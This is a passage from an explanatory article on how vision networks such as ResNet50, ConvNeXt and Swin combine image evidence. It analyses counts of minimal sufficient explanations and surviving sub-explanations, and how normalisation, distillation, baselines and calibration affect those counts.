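Some search methods use this. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* adapts an algorithm from Ignatiev and colleagues that builds both lists at once. The algorithm picks a minimal set containing at least one concept from each destroying set found so far and tests whether this set is sufficient. If it is, the algorithm removes any unnecessary concepts and records a new sufficient explanation. If not, hiding all the other concepts must destroy the prediction,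 so the algorithm shrinks that remainder to a minimal destroying set and records it in the other list. Each round adds a new set to one of the lists. The method assumes that restoring a concept never changes the label away from the original prediction, so it can check each candidate with a single run. With 150 to 300 concepts to choose from, an image could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, so the researchers had to limit the search to 250 rounds.

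### Reading number, size and survivors together

For each network, Jiang and colleagues report the average number of minimal sufficient explanations per image, their average size, and the number of surviving sub-explanations. None of these measures is enough alone to tell disjunctive from compositional use. Many small explanations suggest disjunctive use, because any one of several small sets of patches is sufficient. Large explanations with many surviving sub-explanations suggest compositional use.

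Two more imaginary classifiers help show why. Classifier C needs all four patches of the goldfinch photograph and gives 0.10 if any is missing. Classifier D, like Classifier B, gives 0.95 if either bird is complete, but still gives 0.60 if only half of one bird, or half of each, is visible.

| Classifier | Explanations | Patches in each | Survivors at 50% | Confidence without 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
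| A: adds up patches | 1 | 4 | 10 of 14 | 0.60 |
| B: needs one complete bird | 2 | 2 | 0 of 4 | 0.10 |
| C: needs every patch | 1 | 4 | 0 of 14 | 0.10 |
| D: prefers one complete bird, accepts half | 2 | 2 | 4 of 4 | 0.60 |

Classifier A loses confidence gradually as patches are removed, while Classifier C's confidence collapses at the first missing patch. The number and size of their explanations don't show this difference, but the survivors do. A lack of survivors is not enough to identify disjunctive use, however, because Classifier C has no survivors and no alternative explanations either. It is a pure AND, so neither "compositional" nor "disjunctive", as Jiang and colleagues use the terms, fits it.

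A network trained on a pure AND rule might not behave like Classifier C anyway. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes a text classifier whose Portuguese training data included invented words, two of which determined a label only when they appeared together. After training, each of these two words still had an effect alone, with a median of 2.4 on the log-odds scale, which is enough to raise a probability from 1% to about 10%. The additional effect of having both was much larger, at about 17, so the network had learned the rule.

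Classifier D scores high on both patterns, with two separate explanations whose sub-explanations all survive. This is possible because "disjunctive" describes how many different sets of patches are sufficient and how small they are, while "compositional" describes what happens within each set when a patch is removed. A network can therefore have several ways to recognise an object and still lose confidence gradually in each of them. ConvNeXt appears to be a real example, with many small explanations and many surviving sub-explanations.

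The table also shows why it helps to read the survivor count alongside the size. Classifier D has only four survivors and Classifier A has ten, even though every sub-explanation of Classifier D survives. A set of two patches has only two non-empty proper subsets, while a set of four has 14.

The number of explanations can also mislead, because it can rise without any new alternative appearing. Suppose Classifier A gave 0.86 instead of 0.80 with three patches visible. Any three patches would then just pass the threshold of 0.855, and the number of explanations would jump from one to four. The classifier would still be adding up the four patches in nearly the same way, but it would now pass the threshold with any one of them hidden. Overlap distinguishes this case from Classifier B, because any two of the four explanations share two patches, whereas Classifier B's two explanations share none.

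Explanations often overlap in Jiang and colleagues' data. For the network with the most explanations, an average image's explanations would cover about 69 patches if none overlapped (12.6 × 5.5), but the grid has only 49. A high average is therefore better evidence of disjunctive use when the explanations are also small and show clearly different parts of the picture.

Even if an image has several sufficient sets, the classifier may not use all of them on the full image. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a text in which the word "amazing" occurs twice. Either occurrence is sufficient on its own, but the second plays no part in the model's decision on the full text. Similarly, Classifier B's results show that it can recognise either goldfinch when the other is hidden, but not whether it relies on one bird or both when both are visible.

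Jiang and colleagues warn against labelling a network compositional or disjunctive from its behaviour on one image. Any of the networks they tested can use either strategy on a particular image, and on many images all of them depend on similar features. The differences between networks show up only in averages over thousands of images.

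## Which networks combine evidence, and which rely on alternatives?

Jiang and colleagues averaged their counts over the first 5,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set for each of 13 networks. Twelve are similar in size, with 19 to 28 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while VGG19 has 144 million. Eleven have ImageNet accuracies between 79.8% and 82.1%, so differences in accuracy can't account for large differences in their counts. The two older networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, reach 76.1% and 74.5%.

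### The counts

The table shows five of the networks. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T are small versions of ConvNeXt and Swin. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer, and distilled DeiT-S is nearly the same network, trained partly to imitate a convolutional one. "Survivors" are the sub-explanations that keep at least 50% of the network's confidence on the full image.

| Network | Explanations per image | Patches in each | Survivors at 50% |
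|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| Distilled DeiT-S | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

The survivor counts fall into two groups. ConvNeXt-T and the four transformers trained without distillation all have more than 2,400 survivors per image. The other convolutional networks have at most 592, and the distilled transformers at most 468. By this measure, ConvNeXt and the non-distilled transformers are much more compositional than the rest. ConvNeXt has no attention layers, so a network doesn't need attention to be compositional.

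The disjunctive networks are less clear. Three versions of ResNet50 with modern training have many small explanations, 9.5 to 11 per image with about six patches each. The original ResNet50 and VGG19 have the fewest explanations of all 13 networks, and theirs are only slightly smaller than those of DeiT-S. With few alternatives and few survivors, they seem closer to the imaginary Classifier C, which needs every patch, than to Classifier B, which needs only one complete bird. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe traditional convolutional networks as more disjunctive. That description fits the three newer ResNet50s, but the original ResNet50 and VGG19 are mainly less compositional.

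ConvNeXt-T combines the two patterns. Its explanations are as numerous and small as those of the newer convolutional networks, but it has about nine times as many survivors as any of them.

The ranking also depends on how much confidence a sub-explanation has to keep. At the 80% level, DeiT-S has 72 surviving sub-explanations, while one of the modern ResNet50s has 194. The two are almost equal at 70%, and DeiT-S has four times as many at 50%. DeiT-S therefore tends to lose a noticeable part of its confidence fairly soon as patches are removed from an explanation, but many of the remaining sets of patches still keep more than half of the confidence. ConvNeXt-T has 980 survivors at 80%, compared with 222 for Swin-T, and Swin-T overtakes it only at 50%.

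### How stable are the averages?

Training starts from random numbers, so two networks with the same design and data can behave differently. To see how much this matters, Jiang and colleagues trained five of the designs themselves, three times each with different random seeds.

| Network | Explanations per image | Patches in each | Survivors at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, modern training | 9.10 ± 0.33 | 5.99 ± 0.13 | 214 ± 68 |
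| Swin-T | 8.51 ± 0.24 | 8.20 ± 0.07 | 6,349 ± 488 |
| DeiT-S | 7.72 ± 1.25 | 8.01 ± 0.74 | 3,731 ± 1,257 |
| Distilled DeiT-S | 10.55 ± 0.57 | 5.72 ± 0.21 | 432 ± 65 |
| LeViT-256 (distilled) | 12.47 ± 0.56 | 5.49 ± 0.16 | 231 ± 42 |

The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across the three runs. For DeiT-S it is a third of the average, so a difference of 20% or 30% between two networks is weak evidence that they really differ. The gap between the two groups is far larger. Three runs are few, but statistical tests confirmed the main differences.

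The differences between networks are much less obvious on a typical photograph than in the averages. On many images, most networks have only a few explanations, of similar sizes. The networks differ mostly in how often they depart from this pattern. Newer convolutional networks and distilled transformers can recognise up to 20% of the images from two patches, while transformers trained without a teacher recognise about 10% this way. A few images also contribute a great deal to an average. For example, distilled DeiT-S had 50 explanations for a photograph of a school bus and 50 for one of a water tower, even when no two could overlap by more than half. The other networks had between 3 and 19.

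This is why Jiang and colleagues warn about single images. A high average for Swin-T is a poor guide to what it did with one photograph of a goldfinch.

### Retraining ConvNeXt and Swin

Finished networks differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which part of a design produces the survivors. Jiang and colleagues therefore changed ConvNeXt-T one feature at a time, trained each new version, and made matching changes to Swin-T.

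Jiang and colleagues began with the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect a unit's value. It grows from layer to layer, and faster with larger filters. After three layers of 7 by 7 filters, a unit draws on an area of 19 by 19 positions, compared with 7 by 7 after three layers of 3 by 3 filters. They replaced ConvNeXt-T's 7 by 7 filters with 3 by 3 ones. In Swin-T, where the size of the attention windows plays a similar role, they reduced the windows to 4 by 4 in the first two stages.

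The number of survivors fell by 42% in ConvNeXt-T and 41% in Swin-T, but both networks still had thousands, far more than ResNet50.

The next change was to the normalisation layers. These keep the numbers inside a network on a steady scale, which makes training faster and more reliable. Each takes a value $a$ and replaces it with

$$\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are numbers the network learns. The types differ in which values they use to calculate $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A channel, in what follows, is the set of values that one filter produces across the whole image.

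- Batch normalisation treats each channel separately and calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ over a batch of training images. Once training is over, it uses stored averages from the training data. It is standard in ResNets.
- Layer normalisation uses all the channels together, for one image at a time. In transformers it does so separately at each position. Swin and ConvNeXt both use layer normalisation.
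- Group normalisation also works on one image at a time, but it divides the channels into groups and calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each group across all positions.

The results for all eight versions were as follows.

| Version | Normalisation | Explanations | Patches in each | Survivors at 50% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, original | layer | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 | 82.1% |
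| ConvNeXt-T, small filters | layer | 9.31 | 6.56 | 3,090 | 81.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T, small filters | group | 6.60 | 7.96 | 7,477 | 82.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T, small filters | batch | 9.31 | 6.50 | 673 | 80.8% |
| Swin-T, original | layer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 | 81.2% |
| Swin-T, small windows | layer | 8.11 | 7.46 | 4,276 | 81.1% |
| Swin-T, small windows | group | 6.57 | 9.42 | 7,039 | 81.1% |
| Swin-T, small windows | batch | 9.40 | 7.18 | 943 | 80.6% |

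Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation removed 78% of the remaining survivors in both designs. ConvNeXt-T ended up close to the modern ResNet50s, and Swin-T not far above them. Jiang and colleagues had not expected normalisation to matter so much.

With small filters, the layer and batch versions of ConvNeXt-T have the same number of explanations per image, and the average size differs by less than a tenth of a patch. On these averages, the size of the explanations does not account for the fall in survivors. The two versions differ in how much confidence they keep when an explanation loses some of its patches.

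Jiang and colleagues write that batch normalisation leads to disjunctive behaviour, with more combinations of fewer patches, but the same figures only partly support this. Batch normalisation gives almost three more explanations per image than group normalisation. Compared with layer normalisation, it gives 1.3 more in Swin-T and no more in ConvNeXt-T. So although batch normalisation made both networks much less compositional, it made ConvNeXt-T no more disjunctive than layer normalisation did.

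Group normalisation raised the number of subsets surviving at the 50% level well above that of the layer-normalised versions, though part of the increase probably comes from larger explanations. The average explanation grew by 1.4 patches in ConvNeXt-T and by 2 in Swin-T, and each extra patch roughly doubles the number of subsets.

The retraining has some gaps. Jiang and colleagues report only one set of results for each version, instead of using three seeds as they did elsewhere. But a fall of 78% in two different designs is much larger than the variation between seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. They also tried batch normalisation only in the versions with small filters or windows, so its effect may not be as strong in the original designs. They say that the changes did not reduce accuracy, but the batch-normalised versions score half a point lower than their layer-normalised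 counterparts, and the batch-normalised ConvNeXt-T scores 1.3 points lower than the original. These differences are probably too small to explain the loss of most of the survivors.

### Do a few channels dominate?

Jiang and colleagues propose that batch normalisation lets a few channels dominate the prediction. If a network's confidence depends mostly on two or three strong channels, it should collapse when hiding a patch deactivates one of them. Hiding a patch should matter less if hundreds of channels each contribute a little.

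The type of normalisation could have this effect because layer normalisation largely cancels a channel's extreme values. Suppose a layer has four channels, with values 1, 2, 3 and 10 at one position. Layer normalisation subtracts their average, 4, and divides by their standard deviation, about 3.5, so the largest value becomes 1.70. If the last channel responds ten times as strongly, with a value of 100, the average and standard deviation also rise, so its normalised value is still only 1.73.

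Batch normalisation rescales each channel using an average and standard deviation stored for that channel alone. If they are 4 and 3, a value of 10 becomes 2 and a value of 100 becomes 32, so normalisation does not limit how large a strong channel's value can get.

The example exaggerates the difference because real layers are wider. With $C$ channels, layer normalisation allows values up to $\sqrt{C-1}$ before the learned scaling, which is about 28 for 768 channels. One channel can still dominate the others, though layer normalisation makes this harder. Jiang and colleagues accordingly describe the effect as a preference that develops during training, not a fundamental difference between architectures.

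Their evidence is a plot of activations, the values that units produce in response to an image. For each channel in the last block, they took the highest activation in each image, averaged these over the images and sorted the channels by the result. In the batch-normalised ConvNeXt-T, the top few channels stand out far more than in the layer-normalised and group-normalised versions. Jiang and colleagues' appendix shows the same trend for Swin-T.

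The plots fit the proposal but don't establish it. A large activation matters only if the rest of the network gives it weight, and a channel with a high average might be high on every image, in which case it wouldn't help distinguish the class from others. The proposal also requires the dominant channels to depend on particular small combinations of patches, which the plots don't show. A dominant channel could instead respond to many patches, each adding a little to its value, and the confidence would then fall gradually.

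A more direct test would be to switch off the strongest channels and see how much confidence each version loses. Earlier results from similar tests seem to point the other way. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compares convolutional networks trained with and without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks with batch normalisation were more robust as the researchers switched off more channels. Batch normalisation also made individual channels less specific to one class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) similarly reports that adding batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers of a network reduced the class information in each unit but left accuracy about the same.

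These experiments compare batch normalisation with no normalisation, while Jiang and colleagues compare it with layer and group normalisation. Both findings could be right, since a network without normalisation might depend most on single channels, one with batch normalisation less, and one with layer normalisation least. But the older results show that batch normalisation does not generally concentrate the evidence in a few channels.

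More recent work on activations is also mixed. In *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025) measured how many activations are exactly zero, which is one sign that a network is relying on fewer units at a time. Batch normalisation made activations less sparse in most layers of a small network trained on handwritten digits, but more sparse in a version of VGG trained on CIFAR-10, with four random seeds for each network. Sparsity differs from dominance, since a layer can have many active channels and still have two with much larger activations than the others. Potgieter and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that, without batch normalisation, a few activations in the deeper layers grow uncontrollably during training.

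Layer normalisation doesn't prevent extreme values either. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a few feature dimensions (the transformer's equivalent of channels) reach exceptionally large values in its general-purpose vision transformer. These values persist from layer to layer and are largest at the output. The final layer normalisation learns to scale them down, and batch normalisation can also suppress them because they are high for all images and patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) similarly reports that, in a transformer trained on images and captions, fewer than ten units in one layer had consistently large activations and seemed to drive the unusual behaviour of certain patches.

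These large values probably do not contradict the counts, because a value that is the same for every image can't help distinguish a goldfinch from a school bus. But they weaken the simple version of the account, in which layer normalisation spreads activation evenly and batch normalisation concentrates it. Whether a few channels determine the class in a batch-normalised ConvNeXt is still unknown.

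### Other ways normalisation could affect the counts

Batch normalisation might reduce the number of survivors for a reason unrelated to dominant channels. Its stored averages come from complete photographs, so they may fit the mostly blurred images in an occlusion test badly, and the error could grow as the test blurs more patches. Layer and group normalisation are less affected because they recalculate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for every image.

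*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a mismatch can be serious. ResNet50 correctly classified 39.2% of ImageNet photographs with noise and other kinds of damage. Recalculating the stored averages from just 32 damaged images, without retraining, raised its accuracy to 48.7%. A batch-normalised VGG19 improved from 35.4% to 45.5%.

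If masked images cause the same kind of error, some of the lost confidence in Jiang and colleagues' experiment comes from a mismatch between the network and the test images, and is a poor guide to how the network combines evidence. A large mismatch should have made the batch-normalised ConvNeXt-T need more visible patches than the layer-normalised version, but both reach 90% of their confidence with six or seven, even though more than 40 patches are blurred. The error might still matter when only three or four patches are visible. Recalculating the averages on masked images and repeating the count would settle this without training a new network.

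Group normalisation calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ across the whole image, so a change in one corner can alter the values in every other corner. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a simple convolutional network that had to output the position of each point in a sequence of 600 random numbers. Each output could draw on only 64 numbers to either side, so the network should have been able to locate only the points near the ends. Without normalisation, it located only those points. With instance normalisation, which calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each channel across the whole sequence, it located every point. Group normalisation had the same effect, and more groups made it stronger.

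This matters for the retraining because the versions with group normalisation were supposed to have small receptive fields. If the normalisation layers carried information across the image, they partly undid that restriction, which might help to explain why ConvNeXt-T with small filters and group normalisation has more survivors than the original. This can't explain the difference between layer and batch normalisation in Swin-T. Layer normalisation in a transformer works at each position separately, so it carries no information across the image. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that batch normalisation does so during training, but not once the network switches to stored averages.

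### Learning from a convolutional teacher

Distillation trains a student network to match the outputs of an already trained teacher network. The student usually learns from the correct labels as well. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the distilled transformers had convolutional networks as teachers. The study includes versions of two of the transformers, DeiT-S and PiT-S, trained with and without a teacher.

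| Network | Explanations | Patches in each | Survivors at 50% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 | 79.9% |
| Distilled DeiT-S | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 | 81.2% |
| PiT-S | 7.89 | 7.49 | 3,862 | 80.9% |
| Distilled PiT-S | 10.06 | 5.86 | 334 | 81.9% |

Distillation reduced the number of survivors by 81% in DeiT-S and 91% in PiT-S. It also produced more explanations and made each almost two patches smaller. The distilled models therefore moved towards disjunctive use on all three measures, whereas batch normalisation mainly affected the number of survivors. Smaller explanations have fewer subsets, so the change in size accounts for part of the fall in survivors.

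DeiT-S keeps its layer normalisation when it learns from a teacher, so a network can have layer normalisation and few survivors. The type of normalisation therefore does not determine how a network uses evidence. VGG19 may be a second exception, because it exists both with and without batch normalisation. If Jiang and colleagues used the version without, something other than batch normalisation must also explain its 330 survivors.

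The students may inherit their teachers' way of using evidence. Jiang and colleagues' cross-testing, which checks whether one network recognises the regions that matter to another, also places the distilled transformers nearer to the convolutional networks. But learning from any teacher might have the same effect, perhaps because a teacher's outputs encourage confident answers on partial evidence. Training the same student with a transformer as its teacher would distinguish these explanations. The third distilled network, LeViT-256, has the most explanations (12.59 per image) and the fewest survivors (254), but it adds little evidence because the study has no version of it trained without a teacher.

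### Training on altered images

Data augmentation means altering the training images, for example by cropping them or changing their colours, so that the network learns from more varied images. The three modern versions of ResNet50 have the same basic design as the original but were trained with much stronger augmentation.

| Network | Explanations | Patches in each | Survivors at 80% | Survivors at 50% |
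|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C1 | 9.52 | 6.37 | 194 | 592 |
| ResNet50-C2 | 11.01 | 5.94 | 89 | 569 |
| ResNet50-D | 9.88 | 6.02 | 147 | 332 |

All three have more explanations than the original, and the explanations are smaller. They also have more survivors, even though smaller explanations have fewer subsets. They therefore became more disjunctive without becoming less compositional. But the rise in survivors is less dependable than the rise in explanations, because the networks that Jiang and colleagues trained with a fourth modern recipe, using three seeds, averaged only 214 survivors.

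Jiang and colleagues attribute the additional explanations to augmentation and take them as a sign of greater robustness. Both claims go somewhat beyond the data. The modern versions were trained with a new procedure, and augmentation is only one part of it. More explanations help against occlusion only if they are in different places, and the count allows them to overlap.

More recent support comes from *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), which tested how well CLIP models, trained to match images with captions, recognise partly covered vehicles. Two of the models had the same architecture and input size, but one was clearly more robust. The study attributes the difference mainly to stronger augmentation, such as cropping and colour changes, and to better training data.

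### Is either pattern preferable?

Jiang and colleagues leave this open, but one of their tentative arguments for compositional use is that it may make a network harder to fool with deliberately altered images. This argument has some indirect support. According to Benz and colleagues, earlier research found that batch normalisation raises accuracy on ordinary images but makes networks easier to fool in this way. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also notes this weakness. Benz and colleagues cite the explanation that batch normalisation shifts networks towards features that are useful but fragile. So the type of normalisation that makes a network less compositional also seems to make it easier to fool, as the argument predicts, but it could well have both effects without one causing the other.

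A disjunctive network might make up for its fragile explanations by having more of them. Jiang and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because the less compositional networks have only about two more explanations per image. They also suggest a published method that combines batch and group normalisation as a possible middle way. It performed better on deliberately altered images and on unfamiliar kinds of images, but recent networks rarely use it.

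Jiang and colleagues also point out that ConvNeXt and Swin usually do better than distilled vision transformers at finding objects in a picture and tracing their outlines. They suggest that using many features, instead of only the most distinctive ones, may help with these tasks. This is plausible, since two patches may be enough to name a bird but not to trace its outline. But the difference in performance is weak evidence, because the networks also differ in other ways that matter for such tasks. Swin, for example, builds up its description of an image at several scales.

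How the cover is distributed may matter more than which pattern is better in general. In the example with two goldfinches, classifier B could still classify the image with one whole bird covered, but not with half of each bird covered. Less compositional networks should therefore have particular trouble with scattered cover, which damages every part of an object a little. In the tests with military vehicles, convolutional networks tended to do worse than transformers under scattered cover. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* attributes this to their local receptive fields. The result fits the counts for older convolutional networks, but the experiments measured accuracy and did not look for sufficient sets, so the cause could be something else.

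No published work seems to repeat the survivor counts on newer networks, or to test directly whether compositional networks are more robust or give better uncertainty estimates. The closest recent work is probably DD-CAM (2026), in which Khadka and colleagues found minimal sufficient sets for six convolutional networks and two vision transformers. All eight are older designs, and the sets consist of internal units instead of patches. DD-CAM measures how far the predicted class's score falls when each unit is removed from the set, which is the first step of a survivor count, but it uses these measurements only to weight its heatmaps.

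## Can the count of surviving sub-explanations mislead?

The case for calling Swin and ConvNeXt compositional rests mostly on one number, the average count of sub-explanations that keep at least half of the network's confidence. That number depends on how gradually confidence falls, the size of the explanations, the way the program counts, the baseline image, the scale of the network's probabilities and the search. Jiang and colleagues tested only the effect of the baseline image. The points below about size, counting and calibration are inferences from their published averages and invented examples, and nobody seems to have checked them against the data for individual images.

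### Larger explanations have more subsets

A set of $k$ patches has $2^k-2$ non-empty proper subsets, which is 30 for five patches and 1,022 for ten. A large explanation can therefore have many more surviving sub-explanations than a small one.

Suppose a network keeps at least half of its confidence as long as no more than two patches of an explanation are missing. An explanation with five patches then has 15 surviving sub-explanations (5 with one patch missing and 10 with two), while one with ten patches has 55. The network tolerates the same loss in both cases, but the second count is almost four times the first.

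Differences in the average size of explanations are too small to explain the reported gaps in the number of surviving sub-explanations. Swin-T has more explanations than ResNet50, and they are slightly larger. If both networks kept the same share of subsets, Swin-T would have about twice as many survivors, but it has 24 times as many. ConvNeXt-T has 18 times as many survivors as ResNet50, even though its explanations are smaller.

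However, Swin-T's average of 7,268 survivors is higher than its other averages would suggest. It has roughly nine explanations of eight patches on average, and nine explanations of that size have at most $9 \times 254 = 2{,}286$ subsets between them. The table gives the same calculation for five networks, using their exact averages.

| Network | Subsets available at the average size | Reported survivors at 50% |
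|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1,040 | 297 |
| Distilled DeiT-S | 540 | 468 |
| DeiT-S | 1,870 | 2,408 |
| Swin-T | 2,280 | 7,268 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 700 | 5,360 |

Five of the 13 networks exceed the limit: ConvNeXt-T and the four transformers trained without distillation. Jiang and colleagues found these same five to be the most compositional. ConvNeXt-T exceeds the limit even at the 80% level, with 980 surviving sub-explanations.

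There are two likely reasons, and both could be at work.

### A few huge explanations, or the same set counted repeatedly

First, a few very large explanations may dominate the average. Suppose an image has eight explanations of seven patches and one of sixteen. The average size is still eight, but there are now 66,542 available subsets, and all but 1,008 of them belong to the largest explanation.

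Explanations of that size exist. Shitole and colleagues found that VGGNet needed at least 11 patches for a fifth of ImageNet images. Jiang and colleagues also report that a significant number of images have larger explanations in the non-distilled transformers than in the newer convolutional networks. Swin-T has about 44,500 explanations across the 5,000 photographs. If only 70 of these had 20 patches each, and half of their subsets survived, those subsets would account for the whole average of 7,268.

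Jiang and colleagues retrained Swin-T with different random seeds and got fairly stable averages, but a few images could still dominate those averages. They used the same 5,000 photographs each time, and a photograph that needs 20 patches in one training run may well need about as many in the next.

The other possibility is that Jiang and colleagues' program counted some sets more than once. If it didn't merge the duplicates in its deletion trees, it counted each set once for every order of removal that leads to it. Neither their paper nor its supplement mentions merging.

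The available code doesn't settle this. The code for the earlier work by Shitole and colleagues, which the user viv92 published as *structured-attention-graphs*, includes a file for building a tree by deleting one patch at a time. But their paper describes the finished diagram as a graph of different patch sets, in which each set should appear once. Jiang and colleagues don't appear to have released their counting code.

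Repeated counting would greatly exaggerate the gap between networks. Swin-T averages 817 survivors per explanation and ResNet50 averages 44. Suppose all of Swin-T's explanations have eight patches and all of ResNet50's have seven.

| | Patches that can go missing | Nodes in an unmerged tree | Different sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-patch explanation | any two | 49 | 28 |
| Eight-patch explanation | any three, and four in a quarter of cases | 820 | about 110 |

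The node counts are close to the published averages for the two networks. On this reading, Swin-T has about four times as many different surviving sub-explanations per explanation as ResNet50, instead of almost 19 times as many, and the difference comes from tolerating one or two more missing patches.

Repeated counting alone is a less convincing reason for ConvNeXt-T's average of 521 surviving sub-explanations per explanation. Its explanations have about six patches each, and one of that size would reach 521 only if almost any two of its patches kept half of the confidence. Some large explanations probably also raise the average.

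Some sets may also be counted twice across explanations. Each explanation has its own tree, so a set that belongs to two overlapping explanations can appear in both trees. This should matter less, because two eight-patch explanations that share four patches have only 15 non-empty subsets in common. These subsets contain at most four patches, so they are among the least likely to survive.

### A constant colour instead of blur

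In their supplement, Jiang and colleagues repeated the count for four networks, setting the hidden pixels to zero (a baseline they call grey) instead of blurring them.

| Network | Baseline | Explanations | Patches in each | Survivors at 80% | Survivors at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | blur | 6.76 | 7.28 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet50 | grey | 6.62 | 7.65 | 21 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | blur | 10.28 | 6.14 | 980 | 5,360 |
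| ConvNeXt-T | grey | 9.38 | 6.98 | 81 | 769 |
| Swin-T | blur | 8.90 | 8.01 | 222 | 7,268 |
| Swin-T | grey | 10.03 | 6.99 | 171 | 1,374 |
| LeViT-256 (distilled) | blur | 12.59 | 5.50 | 55 | 254 |
| LeViT-256 (distilled) | grey | 11.01 | 6.33 | 42 | 235 |

At the 50% level, changing the baseline removes 86% of ConvNeXt-T's surviving sub-explanations and 81% of Swin-T's, but only 21% of ResNet50's and 8% of LeViT-256's. Swin-T's count falls from 24 times ResNet50's to 6 times, and ConvNeXt-T's falls from 18 times to 3 times. For ConvNeXt-T, the effect is about as large as that of switching from layer to batch normalisation, which reduced the count by 78%.

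With either baseline, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T have several times as many surviving sub-explanations at 50% as the other two networks, and LeViT-256 has the most explanations and the smallest ones. Jiang and colleagues cite the number of LeViT-256's explanations and the transformer's lead in survivors as evidence that some of their main conclusions hold with both baselines.

The claim that non-distilled transformers need larger explanations fails when grey replaces blur. With blur, Swin-T's explanations are larger than ResNet50's (8.01 patches against 7.28). With grey, they are smaller (6.99 against 7.65), and Swin-T has 1.5 times as many explanations as ResNet50. Judged only by number and size, Swin-T then looks more disjunctive than ResNet50. The switch to grey also reverses the order of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T at the 80% level.

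Jiang and colleagues suggest that grey may weaken the evidence for every class, including the rivals of the correct one, so that Swin-T needs fewer patches to be confident. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also take the general fall in surviving sub-explanations as a sign that grey disrupts the networks more than blur does. But blur could equally be leaving some useful colour and rough shape behind, which would help a network stay confident as patches disappear.

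The rerun left out nine of the original networks and all the retrained versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T because computing resources were limited. The finding about normalisation and the comparison of DeiT-S and PiT-S with their distilled versions therefore rest on blurred images alone.

### The scale of the probabilities

The likelihood ratio also depends on how a network turns evidence into probabilities. Two networks could rank the same patches in the same order and still get different counts, because one gives more extreme probabilities than the other.

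In an invented example, two networks each assign an image of four patches to one of two classes. The first network's log-odds depend only on how many patches are visible. The second network is identical except that its log-odds are twice as large.

| Visible patches | First network: log-odds | Likelihood ratio | Second network: log-odds | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 3 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.00 |
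| Three | 1.5 | 0.86 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Two | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One | −1.5 | 0.19 | −3 | 0.05 |

In the first network, three patches fall short of the 90% threshold, so the only explanation is all four patches together. At the 60% level it has four survivors, the sets of three patches. In the second network, any three patches are sufficient, so there are four explanations of size three. Their largest proper subsets are pairs, with a ratio of 0.50, so nothing survives at 60%. (At the 50% level the pairs just pass, with a ratio of 0.501.)

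Doubling the log-odds produced more and smaller explanations, with fewer surviving sub-explanations at 60%, the pattern Jiang and colleagues call disjunctive. But both networks rank every mask in the same order and add up the patches in the same way.

Differences of this size occur in practice. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.80. The usual correction for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every score that goes into the softmax by one number, the temperature. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it worked better on image classifiers than the more complicated corrections tested. With two classes, a temperature of 0.5 exactly doubles the log-odds. With 1,000 classes, it only approximately doubles them and can slightly change the ranking of masks.

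*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an average temperature of 0.62 for a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 trained on brain scans. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports 0.25 for a small Swin trained on images of cervical cells. A temperature of 0.25 multiplies the scores by four, and it was the lowest value the search allowed, so the best temperature may have been lower. These figures show that a factor of two is not extreme, although medical images are very different from ImageNet.

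*Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) measured the calibration of two networks from Jiang and colleagues' study on the ImageNet validation set, the source of that study's photographs. ResNet50 was overconfident and Swin-T was underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recent networks, including ConvNeXt, are underconfident on ordinary images, and that temperature scaling largely corrects this in ConvNeXt. So the networks with many survivors tend to give probabilities that are too moderate, and ResNet50, which has few, gives probabilities that are too extreme. We would expect this pattern from the example even if the networks used evidence in the same way.

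It is unclear how much of the gap this explains. Calibration can't be the only influence, because changing the baseline removed 81% of Swin-T's surviving sub-explanations without changing its weights or its confidence on full images. Jiang and colleagues mention calibration only as a possible benefit of compositional use, but moderate probabilities may also make a network look compositional.

### Explanations the search misses

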